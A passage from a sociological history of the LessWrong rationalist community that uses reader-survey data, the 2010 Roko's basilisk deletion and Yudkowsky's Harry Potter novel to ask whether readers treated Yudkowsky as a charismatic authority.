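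Some of his readers wanted more direction than he gave. According to Brennan, people drawn to the Sequences often hope that a trustworthy authority will change how they think and then give them a part in saving humanity. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists learn to distrust mainstream institutions and the usual reliance on scientific experts, and decide to work things out for themselves. Some then find they cannot do it well. In her words, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Readers of the many-worlds essays who could not judge the estimates themselves faced the same difficulty.

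Brennan's evidence cannot show how common this was. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. The same ideals also helped some readers. Mike Blume, a member of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was depressed and out of work when he joined the community. According to Brennan, the community helped him turn his belief in the cause into real skills, and he became less depressed. Where groups did go wrong, either someone other than Yudkowsky was in charge or, as former members of the organisation Leverage Research told Brennan, there was no single wrongdoer.

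## What LessWrong readers believed and did

Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers five times between 2009 and 2014, and most of the surveys drew more than a thousand responses. They are better evidence of how common an attitude was than Brennan's ten interviews, which could not show this. Alexander asked readers what they had read, what they believed and, in later years, how much money they gave away. He did not ask whether they revered Yudkowsky, but devotion should have affected their answers. Readers who took Yudkowsky's word for things would hold his views even on questions they could not judge, and those who felt they owed him something would have sent money or changed their plans.

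### Who answered

Alexander reported the first survey, which had 166 responses, in *survey results* in May 2009. He skipped 2010. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people, and the surveys drew 1,195 in 2012 and 1,636 in 2013. *2014 Survey Results* covers 1,503. From 2011 on, he kept the surveys open for different lengths of time, from 23 to 40 days, so the totals are a poor measure of growth.

Anyone who saw the survey announcement could answer, so the results describe volunteers. In 2012 nearly half of them were lurkers, people who read the site but had never posted, and their answers could hide a small devoted core in the average. Alexander also knew people who seemed to centre their lives on the community but had never taken the survey. Another member counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. Alexander estimated that 500 of the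 2012 respondents had answered the year before, 400 had been around without answering, and 300 were new. Changes in the averages from one year to the next may therefore be due to different people answering.

Few of the readers were autodidacts like Yudkowsky. Respondents to the 2012 survey had a median age of 26; 41% were students, 61% had at least a bachelor's degree and 6% had a doctorate. By 2014 the share with at least a bachelor's degree was 65%. Most respondents had the credentials Yudkowsky lacked or were young enough to be earning them, so exclusion from universities does not explain why they turned to him. But only 39 of the 2012 respondents, about 3%, worked in AI, so few could check what he wrote about it against professional experience.

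### What they had read and what they believed

In the 2012 survey, about 25% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, while 8% had never heard of them. A larger share, about 56%, had read every chapter of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel published by then, and 22% had found LessWrong through the novel. The published 2011 results mistakenly list the 234 people who had only glanced at the Sequences as 32.5% of the 1,090 respondents, when the correct figure is 21.5%.

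| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | – | 23% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Found LessWrong through HPMOR | – | 18% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| Had read all of HPMOR so far | – | – | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Named unfriendly AI as the likeliest great catastrophe | – | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
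| Named an engineered pandemic | – | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Average probability that many-worlds is true | 55.7% | 56.5% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Average probability that cryonics will work | 22.3% | 21.1% | 18.5% | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| Had signed up for cryonics | 1.8% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Median yearly gift to Yudkowsky's institute and its sister organisation | – | – | $0 | $0 | $0 |

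(A dash means that Alexander published no comparable figure. In 2009 the average respondent had read about half of Overcoming Bias.)

Regulars told newcomers to "read the Sequences", but three-quarters of respondents had not finished them. This is little evidence against the essays being a canon, since many churchgoers have never read the whole Bible. But it means most respondents could not have taken all their opinions directly from the essays.

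Alexander asked LessWrong readers which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and most gave a different answer from Yudkowsky, whose main concern was AI. In 2012 only 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, against 23% for an engineered pandemic, and AI did not come first in any year for which Alexander published figures. The question probably understates agreement with Yudkowsky. The median respondent expected the singularity in 2080 in the 2011 survey and around 2090 in the 2014 one, so many would have placed the danger after 2100. These dates are also much later than those in the institute's early papers. Respondents could also have thought a pandemic more likely but AI more neglected.

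In the 2012 survey, respondents gave the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics an average probability of 52%. Yudkowsky had written that the debate should already be over, so readers who had simply adopted his opinion would have answered close to 100%. The answers varied widely, with half of them between 25% and 80%. Still, half of the respondents put the probability at 55% or more.

Alexander also asked about a puzzle Yudkowsky had made famous on the blog, which was whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse, because tiny harms add up. In 2012, 36.8% of respondents preferred the specks and 22.1% the torture, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Nearly two-thirds of those who took a side disagreed with him, even though 62%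 of all respondents were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and should have been unusually receptive to his argument.

Readers agreed with Yudkowsky far more often about Newcomb's problem. In it, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million only if the being predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky had argued for taking just the second box, and 61% of respondents agreed, while 7% would have taken both. In 2009, a few months after his debate with Hanson, 85 of the 114 respondents who had a view (75%) chose Yudkowsky's account of the singularity over Hanson's. They had read slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's.

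Readers accepted some of his conclusions and rejected others, as people usually do when they find a writer persuasive but don't simply obey him. They also distinguished between his cause and his organisation. In 2014 Alexander asked respondents to rate the institute from 1 to 5, and they gave its mission an average of 3.90 and its effectiveness 3.23.

### Money

From 2012, Alexander asked about donations to the institute and to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a sister nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. The 961 people who answered that year had given an average of $309, which implies a total of about $297,000, but at least three-quarters of them had given nothing.

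In Weber's account, followers support their leader with gifts. The typical LessWrong reader did not give to the institute, but this is only weak evidence about how readers regarded Yudkowsky, because the typical reader gave very little to anyone. The median survey respondent in 2012 gave $30 a year to charity, and many respondents were students.

In 2013, respondents who called themselves effective altruists gave an average of $800 to the institute or CFAR, compared with $53 for other respondents. They also gave more to charity in general, $2,503 against $523. This wider giving suggests that many of them gave to Yudkowsky's circle to support a cause they had chosen, rather than Yudkowsky himself. A few large donors may have had other reasons, which would not be visible in the averages.

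### Reading and belief

On the whole, the people who had read the most agreed with Yudkowsky most, as we would expect if the essays changed people's minds. In 2009, those who had been around longest and read the most posts were more likely to believe in many-worlds and cryonics. Alexander thought this was because the blog had treated both topics particularly well. He warned that some of the couple of hundred correlations he had calculated would look significant by chance, but the result for many-worlds appeared again in 2011 and 2012.

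The most thorough analysis is in a comment on *2011 Survey Results*. The commenter combined karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into a single measure of how attached each of 822 respondents was to the community. Strongly attached members gave a higher probability to the many-worlds interpretation and a lower one to God's existence. They also expected the singularity sooner, worried more about a catastrophe, and more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe.

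In 2012 Alexander tested whether people who understood quantum mechanics were more likely to believe in many-worlds. The 175 respondents who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a wave function changes over time, gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%. The average among those who could not was 51.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people in the first group, he could have missed a real difference of several points. Belief in many-worlds did increase with time on the site.

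Deference could explain this, since someone who cannot do the mathematics and comes to believe in many-worlds after two years on Yudkowsky's site may well be trusting him. But a reader could also follow most of his argument without solving the equation, find it convincing and still fail Alexander's test. And if the readers who could not solve the equation had been deferring to Yudkowsky, they would probably have been more confident than those who could.

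The pattern could also appear if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom give many-worlds a 30% probability and half 70%, for an average of 50%. Over two years, half of the sceptics leave and all the believers stay. The remaining 25 sceptics and 50 believers now average about 57%. Yudkowsky's essays called this evaporative cooling. With turnover as high as LessWrong's, such attrition must have had some effect, though nobody measured how much.

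Long-standing members may also have been different from the start. In the 2011 analysis, for example, strongly attached members were more often libertarian, but only time in the community predicted this, not karma or reading. The likely reason is that the oldest members had come from Overcoming Bias, which had a libertarian readership. The other differences, including the one about many-worlds, remained when the commenter left time in the community out of the measure of attachment, so a simple difference between early and late arrivals is less likely to explain them. But people who already liked Yudkowsky's conclusions would also have been more willing to read hundreds of his essays.

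Later surveys made the link between exposure to LessWrong and readers' beliefs look weaker. In 2013, time in the community was not correlated with any of the interesting beliefs, though Brennan, who helped with the statistics, listed only correlations that were very unlikely to arise by chance. Between 2011 and 2014, the share of respondents who had read nearly all the Sequences rose from 23% to 28%, while respondents' average probability for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics fell by nine percentage points.

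Alexander also noticed in 2014 that the same people tended to believe in many-worlds, cryonics and the institute's mission, a pattern he called an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor". These claims have little logical connection, so people who held them together may have been trusting the author who had argued for them all. But the correlations were low. Belief in many-worlds and belief in the institute's mission had a correlation of 0.26, so each accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the other. A taste for science fiction could explain that much, since the correlated beliefs also included radical life extension and the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

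Alexander found it odd that people who supported the institute's mission seemed less worried than others about a global catastrophe. He had probably misread his own column label. The average answer in that column was 72%, close to earlier years' figures for the chance of reaching 2100 *without* a catastrophe. If the column recorded that chance, the supporters were more worried than others, as one would expect.

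### Signing up for cryonics

Yudkowsky and Hanson both recommended cryonics. Signing up cost money, so it is a better test of commitment than stating a belief. In 2012, 44 survey respondents (3.7%) had signed up, a small share but much higher than in the general public. When Gwern analysed the survey data in *LessWrong and cryonics*, the cryonics provider Alcor had 1,062 people signed up worldwide.

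Alexander found that veterans were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for cryonics, even though they thought it less likely to work. In 2013, 13% of veterans had signed up and no newcomers had, but veterans put the chance of reviving someone frozen today at 15% on average, compared with 21% for newcomers. The previous year's results were similar. Alexander thought that veterans had learned to take good bets at long odds. If signing up is worth the money whenever the chance of success is above 2%, as it was for the cryonics customer in the earlier example, it is well worth it at 15%.

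The result also has a more worrying interpretation. People who sign up for something they have come to doubt would resemble Weber's obedient follower.

However, this comparison used the averages of two groups, which may not describe any individual. As Gwern points out, the veterans might include some optimists, who sign up, and many pessimists, who do not. Mitchell Porter, another LessWrong user, found roughly this pattern among the 2013 veterans. Those who had signed up gave cryonics an average 26% chance of working, and those who had not gave it 12%. The 2011 evidence fits less well. In one analysis, the 36 people who had signed up averaged 21%, less than the 27% of those still considering it.

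Gwern then pooled the five surveys, excluding people who said they had answered before, which left 3,920 responses. About 36% of these lacked an answer to at least one of the three relevant questions. Among the rest, karma correlated at 0.06 with willingness to sign up for cryonics and at −0.04 with the estimated chance that it would succeed. The estimate and willingness to sign up correlated at 0.27. People's own opinions of cryonics thus predicted their plans much better than their standing in the community did, though neither predicted them well. Gwern meant to compare a model in which karma directly affects signing up with one in which it does not, but published no results from the comparison.

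Most readers did not act on their own estimates. The median respondent in 2012 gave cryonics an 8% chance of working, which would justify the cost under the assumptions in the earlier example, but 15% of respondents admitted they were procrastinating. Many more people would have signed up if readers had treated Yudkowsky's recommendation as a command.

### Whether it made them better reasoners

Weber held that a charismatic leader must benefit his followers, and the Sequences offered readers better thinking. CFAR put five questions about common reasoning errors in the 2012 LessWrong survey, and a CFAR researcher compared the third of respondents most strongly tied to LessWrong with the third most weakly tied.

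One question was a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. In an earlier study, 13% of Canadian students answered correctly. Among survey respondents, 31% of those with weak ties to LessWrong and 58% of those with strong ties did.

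Another question was which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and the other with 15, has more days when over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples vary more. In the original experiment 22% of participants answered correctly, compared with 75% of the weakly tied respondents and 93% of the strongly tied. Differences in intelligence explained little of the gap between the two tied groups. When the researcher controlled for test scores, it shrank from 27 to 24 points on the puzzle about Anne and from 18 to 16 on the hospital question.

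On a third question, about 90% of each group were willing to wait 60 days for $75 rather than take $55 immediately, compared with just under half of the students in an earlier study.

Strongly tied members may have done better because they had seen the questions before. The hospital problem comes from a famous 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose research the Sequences often drew on. Recognising a textbook example is easier than reasoning well about a new problem. Someone suggested that keen members had taken more trouble over the survey, and another user checked this by counting unanswered questions. People who got the puzzle about Anne right left about 17 blank and those who got it wrong left about 18, which was not a significant difference.

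The results on calibration were worse. A person is well calibrated if the things she considers 50% likely turn out to be true about half the time. This skill is central to reasoning with probabilities, and people can improve at it quickly with practice. In 2011 respondents were reasonably well calibrated when they guessed the year of Newton's *Principia*. In 2012 Alexander asked them to guess within 20 years when Thomas Bayes was born (1701) and to say how confident they were. Those who were about 50% confident were right 17% of the time. Some 210 respondents with at least two years' membership and at least 100 karma did just as badly. In 2013 he asked for the population of Europe, and those who were about 50% confident were right 15% of the time.

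A single question is a poor test, though. If most people share a false impression, for instance that Bayes must have lived later because his statistics seem modern, even those who are usually careful will get it wrong. In 2014 Alexander asked ten questions. He found respondents badly underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones, and wrote that most of them "continue to neglect the very basics of rationality". A commenter who added up each person's answers got a milder result. On average, people expected to get 4.79 questions right and got 4.40. Those who had read the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning, overestimated their score by 0.23 of a question, compared with 0.39 for all respondents.

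Alexander reported these failures on the site Yudkowsky had founded, and after the 2012 result he openly wondered what the community was for if it could not overcome even this bias. In 2014 other members responded by reanalysing his data. They treated the essays as a course that should produce measurable results but might not have. A few respondents in 2012 were harsher. When Alexander asked for a short description of LessWrong, one wrote "EY cult", using Yudkowsky's initials.

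### After the leading writers left

According to a history on LessWrong's wiki, the first version of the site began winding down in 2014, mainly because Yudkowsky and other leading writers had left. The 2014 reader survey still drew 1,503 responses in 27 days, close to the 1,506 that the 2013 survey drew in its first 23 days, so Alexander saw no good evidence of a decline.

People were spending less time on the site. The median survey respondent spent 15 minutes a day there in 2011, 10 in 2012 and 2013, and 5 in 2014. There were also few new writers. In 2012, 102 respondents had ever posted in Main, the more prominent of the site's two sections. The number was 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014, although those surveys had several hundred more respondents. When Alexander asked for favourite posts in 2014, ten posts got at least five votes. Seven were essays Yudkowsky had written before LessWrong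 existed, and the other three were Alexander's own.

After LessWrong declined, many of its readers gathered at Slate Star Codex, the blog Alexander had started in 2013, which became the busiest meeting place in the scattered community. A 2016 survey of that wider community drew 3,083 responses, about twice as many as LessWrong's last survey. The decline itself does not show whether readers had been devoted to Yudkowsky, and neither does the lull on SL4 after he stopped visiting. Their move to Slate Star Codex is more informative, because they had found another writer they liked and could go on discussing the same ideas without Yudkowsky.

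That year Alexander joked that rationalism was "the belief that Eliezer Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph". He took it back in the next line and compared the community to a tribe that had gathered round a flag and then developed its own culture. Over the next year a member called Vaniver took charge of LessWrong as its "benevolent dictator for life", a title borrowed from open-source software. He chose Oliver Habryka to form the team that rebuilt the site.

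## The deleted post of July 2010

Yudkowsky rarely told LessWrong's readers to do anything, so they had few chances to obey him in Weber's sense, which means following an order regardless of what one thinks of its content. The clearest chance came in July 2010, when he deleted another user's post and forbade everyone to discuss it.

The user, who wrote as Roko, had argued that a benevolent superintelligence would want people to create it as early as possible. It might therefore commit to punishing anyone who knew that humanity was at risk but did not give all their disposable income to reducing the danger. The threat would apply especially to people who had thought of it, since nobody can respond to a threat they have never imagined. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

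Roko was drawing on a decision theory that Yudkowsky had invented for cases like Newcomb's problem, in which one agent's choice is linked to another's prediction of it. According to the community's wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, other users broadly rejected the argument. They objected that once the AI existed, torturing people could not change what they had done, so it would waste resources. The AI would do better to let people believe the threat and never carry it out. People could rule out such a bluff only if they understood the AI in far more detail than any human could.

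Rob Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko was arguing against building the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. Roko did not intend the argument as an appeal for money. When one commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not donations, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

### The order and the reasons for it

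In his reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, partly in capital letters, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He gave two reasons for banning the post. Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute had terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want other people to have them. He also thought people who imagined such an AI in enough detail might give it a reason to carry out its threat, though he doubted anyone, including himself, knew enough to do so.

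He then deleted the post and the discussion under it. The anthropologist Beth Singler (2016), in *dont read this post*, quotes a notice stating that the original post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". According to the notice, this was reason enough for the shutdown even if everything in the post was false. The notice also read: "All comments on the banned topic will be banned."

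Yudkowsky later gave a longer explanation on Reddit. He regretted yelling at Roko and wrote that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument. He had feared that some unknown variant might work, and since nobody could benefit from hearing about it, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was also indignant that Roko, who thought the idea might get people tortured, had put it on the public internet. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of the community, reports that he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

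A commenter on Bensinger's post thought the original reply showed that Yudkowsky had been genuinely scared and had found the argument at least plausible. His later explanation was more than an excuse, because he had already mentioned the nightmares in the July 2010 reply, along with his doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But in the same reply he also wrote that Roko might have given superintelligences more motive "to do extremely evil things". Readers could hardly have guessed from this that he considered Roko's version obviously wrong, so the order they received was more alarming than the one he later described.

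The ban lasted several years. By 2014 users were discussing the basilisk openly in a LessWrong thread, and Bensinger later told readers the ban was no longer in effect.

### Why people kept quiet

Yudkowsky did not ban Roko, who deleted his own account soon afterwards. Many who had seen the post kept its contents to themselves, and one user complained that they all declined to share it. They may have agreed that the idea was harmful or trusted Yudkowsky's judgement, but he could also delete whatever they wrote.

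Yudkowsky's control of LessWrong explains much of the silence there. In December 2010 a user in the thread *Best career models for doing research?* wrote that he had been puzzled that nobody answered his only comment about Roko's post, until he checked and found it gone. In the comment he had asked for a chance to edit it if he had crossed a line, but nobody had contacted him. He had not obeyed anyone, since he had tried to speak and his comment was hidden. But Yudkowsky had no such control over other websites. One critic, who had not yet read the post, announced that he had backups of everything deleted from LessWrong. Anyone with a copy of the post could have published it elsewhere, so those who did not must have had some other reason.

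Several of them agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. One reader wrote that the post had struck him as dangerous, and that Roko had seemed to accept this after some discussion. A researcher who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford recognised the post as a garbled version of his own ideas. He thought that hearing it would do most people more harm than good, but that deleting it had been a mistake. Each man had judged the content for himself and would presumably have kept quiet without an order, so neither was obeying in Weber's sense.

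People who had not seen the post had to rely on somebody else's judgement. One was willing to take Yudkowsky's word for it, "as he knows far more about AI than I". Another argued that he had earned enough credibility on other topics for readers to trust him on this one. Both resemble the cryonics customer who relied on an author's record, and Zagzebski would call this deference to an epistemic authority. Charismatic authority would also require them to feel that they owed him their silence, and no one expresses that feeling in the surviving comments.

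The ban made deference harder to avoid. A reader who doubts an ordinary argument can ask for the reasons, but one defender of the ban pointed out that anyone who understood why this idea was dangerous would already know the idea. Yudkowsky's earlier role-play wagers had also asked readers to accept a result without seeing how he had reached it. Readers could ignore those results, but after the ban they had to decide whether to keep quiet about the idea.

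Some readers did not trust Yudkowsky this far. One wrote that experts are often overconfident just outside their own field. He thought Yudkowsky was brilliant on rationality but became emotional about risks and made beginners' mistakes. He had nearly told Yudkowsky to "Go read the sequences!" before remembering that Yudkowsky had written them. Another critic told Yudkowsky that he was the community's leader by default, so remarks that would seem glib from anyone else sounded threatening from him. This critic also noticed that most of the people who objected to the ban were outside the circle around Yudkowsky and the institute. Loyalty could explain this, but insiders were also more likely to know the decision theory behind the post.

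Nobody can tell how many people kept quiet for each of these reasons. Moderators removed comments that discussed the idea, so some of the dissent is missing. One supporter of the ban also wrote that he was reluctant to defend it because he might make the idea more dangerous, and he suspected that this was why most people who spoke up opposed the ban.

### The protests

Some protesters objected to the reasoning behind the ban. A defender argued that even a trillionth of a percentage point added to the chance of an AI going wrong would outweigh the value of a blog post. Critics answered that nobody could estimate such a small change in risk, or even tell whether it was an increase or a decrease. They said that deleting posts made the community look paranoid, which might drive away people who could have helped make AI safe. They also warned that the same excuse could justify almost anything.

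One user wanted an apology and a public, consistent moderation policy. If the blog belonged to its community, he asked, "why is there dictatorial post deletion?" In Weber's terms, he was asking for legal authority, under which the rules would also bind Yudkowsky.

In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel, the angriest protester, promised to retaliate. Whenever Yudkowsky took what he called a 0.0001% step, he would send emails or make phone calls to promote a law that he thought would make the first superintelligence less likely to be friendly. He was also building a website to show posts as they disappeared from LessWrong. Other users voted his post down to −75. This is poor evidence that they approved of the deletions, because he was threatening everyone's future to change one moderator's behaviour, which was much the kind of blackmail Yudkowsky had told people to ignore. The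 post stayed on the site, so the ban evidently did not cover attacks on it.

### How the idea spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that the site's users believed Roko's argument. Those users could not explain on LessWrong what they actually thought, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the story for several years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

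By then many outsiders believed that someone had used the basilisk to frighten people into giving money to AI research. Bensinger found that no one ever cited an example of this, and he placed much of the blame on LessWrong's moderation. In *Todays xkcd*, the thread about the webcomic, one user wrote that Yudkowsky should have foreseen that his reaction would make the idea better known and damage the site's reputation. A commenter on Bensinger's post cautioned that we hear only about censorship that fails. That is a fair point about censorship in general, but this ban gave many more people a chance to learn of an idea that Yudkowsky had wanted nobody to think about. Members openly told him that he had blundered, and he came to agree with them about the deletion.

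### Votes, karma and a charge for replies

LessWrong normally dealt with bad posts by voting. Anyone with a few karma points could publish, and posts that readers disliked lost points and were less likely to be promoted. One critic argued that the deletion was therefore unnecessary, because few people would have read an unpopular post anyway. When the site opened, Yudkowsky had asked members not to discuss AI for a while, so that LessWrong could establish itself as a site about rationality, and had later asked them to ease off their arguments about gender. He did not enforce either request with deletions.

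The Oxford researcher spent about half an hour trying to think of another topic that might lead to a similar ban and could not find one. He offered to bet $500 against $50 that no other topic would be banned in the next 20 months, excluding cases such as stalking, threats and spam. Someone replied that the bet could create perverse incentives.

In 2012 the site introduced a milder control, deducting karma from users who replied to heavily downvoted comments. Alexander asked about this "troll toll" in that year's survey.

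| View of the charge | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproved | 194 | 16.4% |
| Approved | 178 | 15.0% |
| Had no opinion | 249 | 21.0% |
| Had not heard of it | 375 | 31.7% |
| Did not answer | 187 | 15.8% |

Among those who took a side, 52% disapproved. Members were evidently willing to disagree with the people who ran the site, at least in an anonymous survey. But the charge applied to everyone and readers could see how it worked, whereas they could not examine the idea Yudkowsky had banned. Alexander's published results include no question about the ban, so the poll does not show how many readers supported it.

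### Implicit religion, or a moderator at work

Singler interprets the episode as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought or behaviour among people who do not consider themselves religious. Her article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, how the community reacted, and how people came to expect the singularity to be a being with a will of its own. Her title compares the thought experiment to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could lead to hell. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, she calls it interesting that an explicitly secular community would think this way.

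Roko's argument does resemble Pascal's in that an immensely powerful being punishes people for what they failed to do before they met it. But Pascal used the threat as a reason to believe, while Roko treated it as a reason not to build the AI. Gwern reported that only a few LessWrong users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, which limits how far Singler's reading applies to the whole community.

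Her reading also applies more to the imagined AI than to Yudkowsky. He told readers to ignore the threat, when a leader who wanted to exploit their fear could have told them to donate and be safe. He also thought a well-designed AI should act to cancel out any motive for such blackmail. He looked most like a religious figure when he decided which knowledge was too dangerous for other people.

Moderators on every kind of forum delete posts. LessWrong ran on code from Reddit, where, according to a commenter on Bensinger's post, moderators remove comments without telling the people who wrote them. The same commenter wrote that a program on Reddit's technology forum removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's reason for deleting Roko's post was much less common: he said that thinking about it might hurt people. Users can usually recognise spam or abuse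 for themselves, but those who had not read the post had only the word of Yudkowsky and a few others that it was dangerous.

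## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, 2010 to 2015

Yudkowsky was five months into a Harry Potter novel when he deleted Roko's post. He began posting the novel in February 2010 on FanFiction.Net, where amateurs publish stories about other authors' characters, and finished it on 14 March 2015, after 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. His pen name there was "Less Wrong", which may help explain why so many of the survey respondents had found the LessWrong website through the novel.

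In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and they teach Harry science at home. At eleven he goes to Hogwarts, the school for wizards, finds that nobody there has studied magic properly, and starts running experiments. The story covers one school year and includes a murder, a prison break and a favourite teacher who turns out to be the villain, Voldemort, so a reader could enjoy it without caring about cognitive science.

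Nobody has an exact count of its readers. A line from Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, quoted in an index of the blog, puts them in the hundreds of thousands. The novel had nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.Net by early 2017, according to its entry on Fanlore, a fan-run encyclopedia, although one person can review many chapters. In March 2012 a LessWrong thread about the book reached 1,000 comments so quickly that a member had to open *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 12* (2012).

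### The 2-4-6 task

Many early chapters of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* are named after real concepts, such as "The Planning Fallacy" and "The Efficient Market Hypothesis". In chapter 8, "Positive Bias", Harry tests Hermione Granger with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Harry has a rule that some triplets of numbers fit, including 2-4-6. He writes the rule down and gives her the folded paper to keep, so that he can't change it later. She can propose as many triplets as she likes before guessing the rule, and he tells her whether each one fits.

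Hermione tries 4-6-8 and 10-12-14, then 1-3-5, and all of them fit Harry's rule. She guesses the numbers must go up by two. Harry hints that most adults get this wrong, so she tries some larger steps and guesses the numbers must go up by equal amounts. The rule he wrote down is only that the numbers must be in increasing order.

Her first tests could not have exposed her mistake. Suppose she had thought "up by two" and "any increasing numbers" equally likely. Both rules predict that 10-12-14 will fit, so Harry's yes doesn't change the odds, and a hundred more answers like it wouldn't either. The triplet 1-2-3 would have ruled out her guess, because it fits only the broader rule. She had tested only examples she expected to fit, which psychologists usually discuss as a form of confirmation bias. Such tests can still expose a mistake when the real rule is narrower than the guess. If the rule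 had been even numbers going up by two, 1-3-5 would have failed and shown that her guess was wrong.

Readers can check this by playing the game with a friend, so they do not have to trust Yudkowsky. The blog post *Positive Bias* (2014) copies out the start of the scene as a reminder to try the game. Another reader's post, also called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2021), sorts extracts from the novel by the concept they explain, like notes on a textbook.

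But readers also form an opinion of the author. Harry knows more psychology than the adults around him, and he can only know what Yudkowsky knows, so it is reasonable to infer that Yudkowsky is at least as clever as Harry. The story is much weaker evidence that he is probably right about other things. Harry knows the rule on the paper because he wrote it, just as Yudkowsky knows every secret of the world he is describing. Yudkowsky lacks that advantage in real life, where nobody has written down in advance how a superintelligent machine will behave.

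### An example who does not exist

If anyone in the novel shows readers a path, as Weber's exemplary prophet does, it is Harry, a character Yudkowsky made up. Harry is also a flawed model, because his overconfidence gets him into serious trouble. In chapter 8 he makes a grand speech to Hermione, who calmly replies, "And?" In a discussion of the chapter at *We Want MoR*, a podcast about the book, one contributor found Harry arrogant "almost to a comical level" and noticed how much Hermione's lack of awe unsettled him. Yudkowsky is unlikely to have wanted readers to treat recognizing genius as a duty, since he makes a joke of a genius who expects that recognition.

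The path has some religious features. Harry realises that Dementors, the creatures that guard the wizards' prison, are shadows of death, and he destroys one by refusing to accept that people must die. At the end he plans to give everyone back their health and youth. In his early papers, Yudkowsky had promised endless life as an engineering project. The novel put that hope into a story with a hero and a good deal of grief, so its emotional appeal is much stronger than that of the essays. Sonia Joseph, who felt out of place at her high school in Massachusetts, first read the novel at fourteen and read it four times in her teens, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*. She said it appealed to "smart outsiders". She then looked for Yudkowsky's other writing.

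In the notes he published with the chapters, Yudkowsky also showed readers how someone might apply the method to ordinary work, including the times when it failed. In August 2013 he gave 75% odds that he would post chapter 97 on the 14th, and he did. In another note he admitted that his brain seemed to be "refusing to update" on the evidence that readers liked the parts he had hated writing.

He made readers practise too. In 2012 he stopped the story with Hermione facing prison and let them work out how Harry would save her. Together they found almost the whole solution, though several complained that their exam results had suffered. In HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, he told readers that he did not lie to them and that their job was "to outwit the universe, not the author". For the climax, in 2015, he gave them 60 hours to get Harry, naked and holding only his wand, past Voldemort and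 36 armed followers. If they failed, they would get a shorter and sadder ending, but they succeeded. The readers had to prove themselves, rather than the leader as in Weber's account, and their answers counted whoever sent them in.

Other writers have taught through fiction without acquiring a following. Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* (1884), to which a reviewer for Vice compared the novel, explains higher dimensions through the adventures of a square, and Jostein Gaarder's *Sophie's World* taught the history of philosophy to millions. The difference seems to lie more in what readers could turn to afterwards than in the fiction itself. Yudkowsky's readers could go on to several hundred essays, a forum, workshops and a cause, while Abbott's and Gaarder's books ended with the lesson. Ayn Rand, whose circle Yudkowsky had used as a warning, also offered her readers a philosophy to live by and a group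 that was living by it.

### Hoods and ranks

Two of Yudkowsky's earlier stories are about groups of rationalists with ranks and rituals. In "Initiation Ceremony" (2008), a young man goes down a torchlit stairway to a meeting of a secret Bayesian society, whose robed members give him a probability problem. In "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a human starship meets two alien species whose morals the crew finds intolerable. The officers have titles such as Lord Pilot, and a hooded Confessor watches over their sanity. He has sworn never to take command, but he may stun an officer who goes insane.

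Yudkowsky evidently enjoyed the trappings of a secret order, and he thought people valued knowledge more when they had to earn it. The same idea reappears in the novel as the Interdict of Merlin, which prevents wizards from writing down their most powerful spells. But the candidate in "Initiation Ceremony" needs Bayes' theorem, which Yudkowsky had already explained to the public for free. And the Confessor's job is to restrain a leader, a check that Weber's charismatic leader does not have.

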